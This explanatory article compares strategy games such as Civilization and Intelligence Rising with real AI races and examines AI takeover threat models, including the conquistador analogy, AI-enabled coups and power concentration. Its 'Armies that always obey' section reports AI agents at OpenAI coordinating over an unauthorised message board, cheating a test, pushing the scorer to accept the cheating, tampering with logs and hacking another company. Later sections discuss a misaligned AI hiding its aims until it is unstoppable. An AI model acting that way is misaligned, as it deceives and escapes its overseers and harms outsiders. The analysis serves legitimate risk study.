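Anthropic argues that a large American lead over China would make safety precautions easier to take, and the reviewer's game fits this argument. But it was a single game against weak computer opponents, and the rules let the leader wait for safety technology without losing anything. The reviewer already considered superintelligent AI one of the greatest risks to humanity, so the review can't show whether the mod persuades anyone.

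### Criticism of the mod

The reviewer mainly objected to the mod as a lesson because players know exactly when disaster will strike. Nobody knows how much real AI research would be too much, and that uncertainty changes how a sensible person should play. Suppose the world's research centres add 10 points a turn, and a player needs 70 more turns to win. Starting from zero, the counter will reach only 700, which is below the disaster threshold, so the player can safely continue at full speed. If the same research instead carried a 1% chance of disaster each turn, the total risk over 70 turns would be about 50%.

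Mike Cook, who created the game-designing program Angelina, criticised the mod's message in a blog post called *Scientific Victory*. The MetaFilter discussion *We have to be twice as careful when talking about difficult topics* (2018) quotes the post at length. Cook pointed out that a rogue AI in the mod always takes over unless players prevent it, though the designers could have made a takeover possible but not certain. He took the message to be that AI is fundamentally unsafe and that any experiment with it will destroy civilisation.

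Cook also thought Cambridge's name would make players take this message more seriously than if a hobbyist had made the mod. The game's solution is to build safety labs, which he assumed were modelled on CSER. Rock Paper Shotgun reports that he felt the project was "more like a branding activity for the lab" than an effort to inform the public.

Cook is right that the rules assume the conclusion. A player who loses to a rogue AI learns nothing about how likely one is, because the designers put it in the game. But his summary of the message goes too far, since players can do a great deal of AI research and win safely if they keep the counter below 800. CSER's interest in the subject is a reason to examine its claims carefully, though it doesn't make them false. Rock Paper Shotgun's reviewer thought the mod didn't exaggerate the danger but gave players too little reason to believe in it. The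 mod adds articles explaining the arguments to the game's encyclopedia, but the reviewer found them only after finishing.

Several people in the MetaFilter discussion objected to *Civilization* itself as a way to teach serious ideas. One argued that its list of technologies presents history as a single path along which every society advances. The mod's designers inherited such assumptions from the original game, so players may absorb them without noticing.

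### Intelligence Rising

Avin also helped create Intelligence Rising, a role-playing game in which people act as governments and companies in an AI race. *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (2019), which presents an earlier version, gives several reasons for using role-play, including identifying important decisions in advance and showing researchers the gaps in their knowledge. In *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024), Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues describe what happened in 43 games, totaling almost 200 hours, played between September 2020 and July 2024.

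Four teams usually play, representing the United States, China and two technology companies, such as Alphabet and Tencent. Each turn covers two years. A team describes up to two actions in its own words, such as signing a treaty or hiring a rival's researchers, and decides how to divide its AI research. It can keep these choices secret. All the teams commit to their choices before learning what the others have done, and then a facilitator decides the results, often with dice. Teams have scores for military power, cyber power and influence, which the game calls soft power.

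In the game, AI research has four levels. The last leads to what the designers call radically transformative AI, which would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did. A team that builds it rolls dice to find out whether it is safe.

The games had the research loop familiar from 4X games, with companies recruiting researchers and favouring projects that would increase their capacity for further research. Yet the leader often failed to pull ahead of the others, and several teams frequently reached the final level on the same turn. Theft of AI models and research secrets was among the most common events, and a team with strong cyber power could steal from one that was ahead in research. In quite a few games, the second-placed team attacked the leader to stop it finishing. Occasionally a team gained a decisive strategic advantage from cyber power alone, before anyone had built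 the most advanced AI.

Agreements to slow down or develop AI jointly were rare, and at least one party usually broke them. In about a third of the more recent games, competition for chips led China to invade Taiwan. The invasions slowed AI development, especially in the West, but didn't stop it. The games that went well usually involved cooperation between governments, often with a pause before the final level. But no team that built the most advanced AI delayed using it because of safety concerns, although the facilitator offered that choice in almost every game.

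### How the rules shape the results

Gruetzemacher and colleagues are open about the limits of their evidence. The same three people helped design the game, ran it and reported what they had learned. They recorded events for only 17 of the 43 games and had to rely on memory for many of the others, though they had also written reports for clients after about a quarter of all the games. Each wrote answers to three broad questions, and then a colleague who hadn't run any games led a session in which they grouped the answers into themes. This method is good for collecting impressions but can't produce reliable frequencies, and the paper reports most results as "often" or "in quite a few games".

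Some of the results also follow closely from the rules.

| What often happened | What made it likely |
|---|---|
| Governments fell behind the companies | New AI systems caused social problems unless governments acted in advance |
| Several teams reached the final level together | The facilitator could announce a key discovery that every team could use |
| Teams built up military and cyber power | Both counted towards victory |
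| Parties broke their agreements | The facilitator could ask each party in secret whether it wanted to comply |
| American policy changed suddenly | A dice roll decided a presidential election every two turns |

The designers had reasons for these rules, since real governments do react slowly to new technology and real elections do change policy. But if a designer writes a rule that makes governments slow because he or she believes they are, playing a hundred games under that rule adds no evidence for the belief. The games can show what might follow from the belief, such as which plans fail when governments are slow.

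The facilitator's decisions also matter, since the rules can't cover every action players invent. If the American team tries to nationalise a company, the facilitator may require an extra roll to represent opposition in Congress. When the Chinese team tries this, it usually succeeds. Gruetzemacher and colleagues conclude that China's ability to take control of its companies is often an advantage, but this conclusion partly reflects how they ruled on such attempts.

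The players are another source of bias. At least 39 of the 43 games included people who worked, or were training to work, in AI development or governance, and five took place at conferences of the Effective Altruism movement, where concern about AI risk is common. Most players came from Europe and North America. The teams playing China tended to take AI safety at least as seriously as those playing the United States, but this reflects how these players imagined the Chinese government.

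The refusal to delay is harder to explain by the players' backgrounds, because many of them already worried about AI safety and had spent the game talking about it. The rules may still have encouraged it, since waiting risked losing to a rival and causing a catastrophe had no consequences outside the game. Players also knew that the session was about to end, so they had little reason to protect their reputations or keep promises for the sake of future cooperation, whereas governments and companies don't know when their dealings with each other will end.

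*Civilization* and Intelligence Rising teach players opposite lessons about being ahead. In *Civilization*, a large lead usually grows until the leader wins, while in Intelligence Rising, rivals steal the leader's technology or attack before the leader can finish. Each lesson follows from how easy the designers made it to copy and attack a leader. Finding out which is closer to a real AI race would require evidence about real-world security, copying and deterrence.

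### What players come away with

The facilitators of Intelligence Rising say the game can greatly change players' beliefs. They report that players became more willing to discuss rapid change from AI and more aware that other people's actions could ruin a good plan. These are impressions from conversations during and just after the games. A separate team was studying the effect more carefully with surveys and interviews.

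The facilitators changed their minds too. They became more worried that an AI race could lead to war, and more willing to accept a Chinese victory if a treaty protected the independence of Western countries. The game clearly affected their judgements about AI, but this doesn't show that those judgements improved. The facilitators had built their own assumptions into the game, so their new views may partly reflect those assumptions.

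These games have a mixed record of prediction. In 2019 the designers made AI advance faster in the game than they expected it to in reality, partly to surprise the players and partly so that world politics would still look familiar at the end. Real progress up to 2024 was closer to the game's pace than to their forecasts, but this was mostly luck, since they hadn't intended that pace as a prediction. The game also focused on giants such as Alphabet and Microsoft and gave start-ups only a small part, although start-ups went on to build many of the leading systems.

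Players often rejected the possibility that a single company could become rich enough to control the future. The facilitators weren't sure whether this was good judgement about markets or a failure of imagination, and they mentioned the 18th-century East India Company as a precedent. Someone who has conquered the world many times in *Civilization* might find the idea easier to accept. That would help if the danger is real and people overlook it because it seems strange, but it would mislead the player if competition between companies makes it very unlikely.

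Kokotajlo's team ran about 25 tabletop exercises while preparing the AI 2027 scenario, with players acting as governments, companies and AI systems. Such exercises can expose gaps in a scenario, because a player acting as the Chinese government may try something the writers hadn't considered. But the team used the exercises to help write the scenario, so similarities between the two are not independent evidence for either.

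Gruetzemacher and colleagues would like other groups, especially outside Europe and North America, to design and run their own games so that people can compare the results. If the same outcome appeared under very different rules and facilitators, it would be less likely to come from one designer's assumptions. A group could also run the same game many times with a single rule changed. If theft were much harder, for example, the leader might pull far ahead more often, and the difference would show how much the usual close finish depends on theft. Designers would still need evidence from real AI companies to decide how hard theft should be.

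## Where does the comparison break down?

Some features of strategy games like *Civilization* make a runaway AI lead look more likely than it is. Others make it look less likely than it is, or make it harder to see who would end up in control.

### Games need a winner

Designers put positive feedback into strategy games partly so that the games will end. Competition in AI doesn't have to end with one country or company winning, so people who play these games may be too quick to expect a runaway lead in AI.

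No empire has ruled the whole world, even though conquest usually gave an empire more soldiers and taxes for its next war. Someone raised this puzzle in the discussion under Kokotajlo's talk *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*. Kokotajlo answered that nobody owns all the money in the world either, although having money makes it easier to get more. He thought large empires struggled to communicate over long distances and to stay united once their enemies were weak and far away. Another participant speculated that premodern empires rarely grew far beyond 60 million people, and that the Mongols, who ruled about 110 million, split in a war of succession within a generation.

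Past empires were limited by their dependence on human messengers, governors and heirs. A state that relied on AI to govern might not face these limits, so the collapse of past empires is only weak evidence that it would collapse too.

### Players can see the score

*Civilization* players can check their rivals' scores and look up what they need to do to win. AI developers keep some of their best models private, different tests give different gaps between the same two models, and nobody knows how large a lead would have to be to decide the outcome.

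pimpale proposes a victory condition for the real world: the leader must be able to stop everyone else from developing stronger technology while continuing to develop its own. A leader would find it hard to tell whether it had reached that point. It would need to know that its rivals couldn't retaliate, for instance with missiles on a submarine it hadn't found, or that retaliation wouldn't do it much harm. A player with twice anyone else's score can attack with confidence, but a government with the same lead might not dare to. Games make domination look too easy in this respect.

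Hidden scores also make it harder for followers to react in time, and players may worry too little about this. pimpale distinguishes covert capabilities from public ones, such as nuclear weapons, which still work when everyone knows about them. If an AI company secretly built a swarm of armed drones, it would be useful only until the government found out. The company couldn't use the swarm as a threat, so it would have to attack. Players are used to watching a leader's score climb for 50 turns and may expect a similar warning in an AI race. They are more likely to get one if the lead depends on large data centres, which are hard to hide.

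### The technology tree is fixed

A 4X game lists every technology in advance, with its effects and the research it requires, so an experienced player knows which resource will matter in 100 turns and starts collecting it now. Real inventions can make a resource worthless or suddenly essential, so a player may be too confident that today's AI leader will stay ahead.

The history of AI itself is an example. According to pimpale, many people thinking about advanced AI in the early 2010s, including the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, doubted deep learning and expected progress from explicit programming. Such a program would not have needed lengthy training, so a government preparing for a race to build one would have hired logicians instead of buying chips.

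pimpale nevertheless thinks people can foresee the most dangerous inventions. He expects advanced AI to develop the easier technologies first, and these are mostly ones that people already predict for the next 20 to 50 years. He points out that H. G. Wells described atomic bombs in a 1914 novel, three decades before anyone built one. But Wells is famous because he was right, and nobody has counted the novelists who were wrong. The mistake about deep learning is at least as relevant.

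Surprises don't always help the followers, though. If the leader's AI systems make most of the inventions, the leader will usually be first to learn which resources have become valuable.

### Players can start again

A player may learn *Civilization* over hundreds of campaigns, usually while leading against weak computer opponents, and can reload a saved game after a mistake. No government or company has ever tried to dominate the world with AI, and none could undo a mistake that way. A player who has practised turning a lead into a victory may therefore underestimate how easily a government or company could waste a real one.

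However, a leader may need only a little more experience than its victims. In *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover* (2020), Kokotajlo argues that an advantage in experience helped the conquistadors, the Spanish and Portuguese adventurers who seized large territories in the early 16th century. The Spanish had already conquered the Canary Islands, and Francisco Pizarro could copy what Hernán Cortés had done in Mexico, while the Incas had never dealt with Europeans. Kokotajlo assumes that no AI would have experience of taking over the world, but suggests that greater intelligence might serve the same purpose.

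### Armies that always obey

An AI developer's lead may consist mostly of AI systems, and those systems may not do what the developer wants. Although unhappy cities can break away in some *Civilization* games, a player's soldiers go where the player sends them, so players think of a lead as something the leader can use.

Disobedience can matter more than a shortage of soldiers. Under Lanchester's square law, Anna's 110 soldiers beat Ben's 100 and 46 of them survive. If six of hers refuse to fight, she still wins, with about 29 survivors. If those six, about 5% of her army, join Ben instead, he has 106 soldiers to her 104 and wins with about 20 left.

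In July 2026, a large number of AI agents that OpenAI was testing worked together over several days to hack another company, Hugging Face. OpenAI was running the agents in separate, supposedly isolated environments, but *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that they coordinated on a shared message board that OpenAI hadn't authorised. According to a short summary with the same title (Greenblatt, 2026), the agents found a way to cheat on a test within four hours, then spent days trying to make the scoring system accept their cheating and even tried to tamper with logs.

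The incident shows that AI systems can act together against their developer's wishes and harm an outsider. The agents were trying to get a better score, so their behavior doesn't show that they wanted power. At least one refused to take part because it considered the activity malicious. The investigators spent only six days at OpenAI, and the company could redact their report, though they state that the report discloses any redaction important to their conclusions.

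In a game, these agents would count as part of OpenAI's strength. In a real contest, a developer and its AI could be separate contenders, and the AI could have its own allies and enemies. Kokotajlo made this distinction in his 2019 argument about gradual AI progress. He thought an AI in the leading project might take over the world if its goals differed from those of its makers, but he didn't expect a group of people to do so.

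A player who overlooks this will be too quick to expect the leading developer to dominate, and will worry too little about the developer's AI. But disobedient AI might also slow the whole race. A developer that catches its systems misbehaving may pause its research, as OpenAI did, or be unable to sell a product that customers don't trust. An AI would get past these obstacles only if it could hide its aims until nobody could stop it.

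### Small groups that conquered empires

Kokotajlo used the example of the conquistadors to challenge a 4X player's natural assumption that nobody can take over the world without being stronger than everyone else combined.

| | Cortés | Pizarro | Afonso de Albuquerque |
|---|---|---|---|
| Began | 1519 | 1532 | 1506 |
| Own soldiers | About 500 at first | 168 at first | Usually about 1,000 |
| Target | Aztec empire, several million people | Inca empire, larger still | Main ports of the Indian Ocean |
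| Local help | 80,000 to 200,000 warriors by the final battle | Inca generals and a puppet emperor | Allies from local conflicts |
| Epidemic | Smallpox, partway through | Yes, along with a civil war | Played no part |
| Result | Took the capital in 1521 | Spanish control complete by 1572 | Carried out his plan by 1513 |

Cortés gained strength as he went. On his march to the capital, Tenochtitlan, he recruited peoples who resented Aztec rule, and once inside he took the emperor hostage and gave orders through him. The Spanish governor sent a force twice the size of Cortés's to arrest him, but Cortés defeated it and added the survivors to his army. The inhabitants then drove him out of the capital with heavy losses. He organised a general uprising and came back with perhaps 200 native warriors for every Spaniard. After the victory, the Spanish broke their treaties with these allies and ruled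 them too.

Kokotajlo concludes from cases like this that military takeover depends largely on persuading people to obey. A conqueror defeats one rival at a time, each victory brings new allies, and people accept the claimant they expect others to accept. He admits that he would have guessed from a list of the conquistadors' weapons and men that they could beat a force about ten times their size, but they defeated empires roughly 10,000 times larger.

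One participant in the discussion of his talk compared conquest to an epidemic. Once each victory reliably gives a conqueror enough strength for the next, the final size of the conquest depends more on how many people there are to conquer than on the conqueror's original advantage. This is snowballing, and it can start with a player who is far from the strongest. The conquistadors are therefore a counterexample to the idea that the biggest player wins, but they support the idea that small advantages can compound.

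Kokotajlo thinks an AI takeover could follow the same course. A group of people with AI advisers might defeat a group without them, and by the end the advisers might be making the decisions. The AI would need to be better at strategy and persuasion than its opponents, but not vastly better.

### Objections to the conquistador argument

Several readers thought Kokotajlo had underestimated the role of disease, which killed enormous numbers of people in the Americas. He replied that disease didn't help Afonso, and that smallpox reached the Aztecs only after Cortés had fled their capital. Smallpox also killed Cortés's allies, but it spread chaos before the final battle, and Pizarro arrived during a plague and a civil war. Kokotajlo accepted at one point that the lesson might apply only to times of general disruption. A period of very rapid AI progress could be such a time.

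The native allies are a bigger problem for his comparison of 500 men with an empire. One participant in the discussion of the talk pointed out that the peoples of Mexico were often enemies and were looking for partners against one another. In the final battle, Cortés's coalition and the Aztec army each had between 80,000 and 300,000 warriors, so the coalition's victory is not surprising. It is more surprising that about 1,000 Spaniards came to rule the coalition, but even this took time. For years they left local rulers in place and collected tribute through the existing system. The last native rebellion against European control in Mexico ended in 1933.

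Kokotajlo started with Cortés and Pizarro, predicted that a third conqueror would fit the pattern, and found Afonso after about 20 minutes of searching. This is a weak test of the pattern because he was looking for successes. He knew of perhaps half a dozen to a dozen expeditions in the Americas that found little and starved, but argued that none had failed against an empire as large as the Aztecs' or the Incas'. The record of attempts elsewhere is less clear, and he suspected that some invasions of India had failed.

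One reader asked why such takeovers are so rare today if small forces can do so much. Powerful states might punish an attempt, the people able to make one may have too much to lose, and many weak countries offer little worth taking. The first two obstacles would also face an AI company that tried to seize a country, but they might do less to deter an AI system acting for itself.

The cases show that a contender's initial share of the world's resources is a poor guide to whether it can take over, so a player who watches only the largest empires will overlook some possible threats. The cases are much weaker evidence of how often such an attempt would work.

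### Taking over from within

A government can also lose power without being defeated by an outside enemy. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) gives the example of Chile, where the armed forces overthrew President Salvador Allende on 11 September 1973. They did so even though his coalition's share of the vote had risen from 36% in 1970 to 44% six months before the coup.

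A 4X game would have given Chile about the same score the day after the 1973 coup as the day before, because it still had the same cities, factories and soldiers. But different people were giving the orders. A 4X player can't lose control this way, because the player is the government and no general can overthrow it.

*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* suggests that a misaligned AI could organise a similar coup remotely. However, the AI would first have to gain command of troops, which the Chilean generals already had.

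People could also use AI to stage a coup. Today a coup needs soldiers to follow illegal orders and officials to keep the government running afterwards, so it can fail if too many of them refuse. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) warns that loyal automated armies and bureaucracies could remove this protection. A head of state who controlled such an army, or the head of a company that had built a hidden loyalty into it, would need very few accomplices. Hackers would also have a new reason to attack, because they could take control of the army's weapons instead of just disabling them, much as a shogi player reuses captured pieces.

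Real armies are less obedient than the ones in *Civilization*, but automation could make them more like the game's. The game would then be a better model of what a ruler could do with an army, though it still wouldn't help predict who that ruler would be.

AI systems might refuse to help, as soldiers sometimes do. *PowerBench* (Martorell, Brau and colleagues, 2026) tested 24 language models with requests for help gaining power or taking it from others, in settings ranging from governments and workplaces to fiction. A response counted as a refusal if it gave the user no significant help.

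| Type of request | Refused |
|---|---|
| User gains power and nobody loses any | 3.1% |
| Someone else loses power and the user gains none | 14.5% |
| User takes power from someone else, all cases | 23.6% |
| User takes power from an individual | 13.8% |
| User takes power from a whole society | 41.3% |
| Comparison requests that shift no power | 20.3% |

The models were more cautious when a whole society would lose power, but they still gave some help with more than half of those requests. When the user claimed to be an AI agent, the odds that they refused requests to help take power roughly doubled, which might make it harder for one AI system to recruit others.

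The requests were single messages that asked for help without naming a method, and the researchers had turned off the models' reasoning. The results are therefore weak evidence of whether a model would carry out a coup. The differences between models are more worrying, because average refusal of the power-related requests ranged from 1% to 35%, and someone refused by one model could try another. The head of an AI company could also train a model not to refuse.

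Martorell and colleagues describe earlier research on people using AI to seize power as largely theoretical. There has been no AI-enabled coup to study, so nobody can give a well-founded probability of one. Still, this research identifies a danger that comparisons of national strength leave out.

### Losing power without a coup

A small group might gain control without overthrowing anyone. Rose Hadshar, a researcher at Forethought, described such an outcome in an interview with 80,000 Hours. In her scenario, elections continue, AI makes people richer, and the candidate who offers voters the most money wins, but a handful of very rich people decide foreign policy, choose what to invest in and influence what everyone believes.

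Her interviewer, Zershaaneh Qureshi, quotes her argument that checks and balances developed over centuries to work at human speed. A court can take months to hear a case, and a group with a vast AI workforce could do a lot in that time. Judges and legislators would have AI too, but they might get it later or have less of it.

Rivalry within the elite may not protect everyone else. Pizarro's conquistadors fought a civil war among themselves, and the Spanish still kept control of Peru.

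Stead and Hobbs raise a similar concern in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, that AI could put unprecedented power in a few hands and leave most people with very little. Such a group could exist in a country that was second or third in the AI race. A lead in the race could still help the group take control, and 80,000 Hours, in *Extreme power concentration*, considers it fairly likely that feedback loops in AI development will put some developers far ahead. It also observes that some of the same conditions would help a misaligned AI seize power, as well as people who control AI. Anyone who used AI to take over a country would have to give that AI the means to do it, and might then lose control to it.

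### Trade and restraint

Usually only one player wins a 4X game, so a deal that makes both sides richer can still be bad for the leader. Countries don't have to see trade this way, because both can gain and neither has to finish first.

Suppose Anna's country produces 110 a year and Ben's produces 100, and trade raises each figure by a tenth, so Anna gains 11 a year. If she conquered Ben's country, she would lose this gain and spend, say, 20 a year on the occupation, so she would need to extract more than 31 of his 100 to be better off. In *Civilization VI* this would be easy, because most of a captured city's citizens stay and work for the conqueror. It would be harder in a real country, where workers can flee, strike or do their jobs badly, and much of a modern economy depends on what they know.

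AI could weaken this argument for peace. Spain took so much treasure from its American colonies that prices rose in Europe, and it didn't need the willing cooperation of skilled workers to mine it. If AI and robots could run Ben's factories, Anna would need only his land, machines and raw materials. Countries can also use trade to dominate others. Afonso wanted the ports of the Indian Ocean so that Portugal could decide who traded there.

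A leader may also choose not to dominate. No rule in *Civilization* rewards a player for sparing a weak neighbour, and many players do things in the game that they would never do to real people. The United States never used its early nuclear advantage against the Soviet Union, and pimpale quotes President Eisenhower's objection to such a war: "There just aren't enough bulldozers to scrape the bodies off the streets." Players who are used to conquering whenever they can will expect too little restraint from real leaders.

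But Eisenhower objected to the number of deaths. In Astral Codex Ten's account of AI 2027, Scott Alexander argues that superintelligence might let a country replace a hostile government without bloodshed. A leader who would never bomb a city might accept that, especially if a rival was about to catch up.

A leader that doesn't want to rule might still stop others from building advanced AI. In 2019 Kokotajlo thought a project that had built an obedient and very capable AI might help the United Nations enforce a ban on unauthorised AI projects. pimpale describes a treaty under which several countries would develop AI together and punish any member that broke away. He counts this as a decisive strategic advantage for the group, because the group could prevent anyone else from catching up. Whether other countries accepted this would probably depend on whether they could join.
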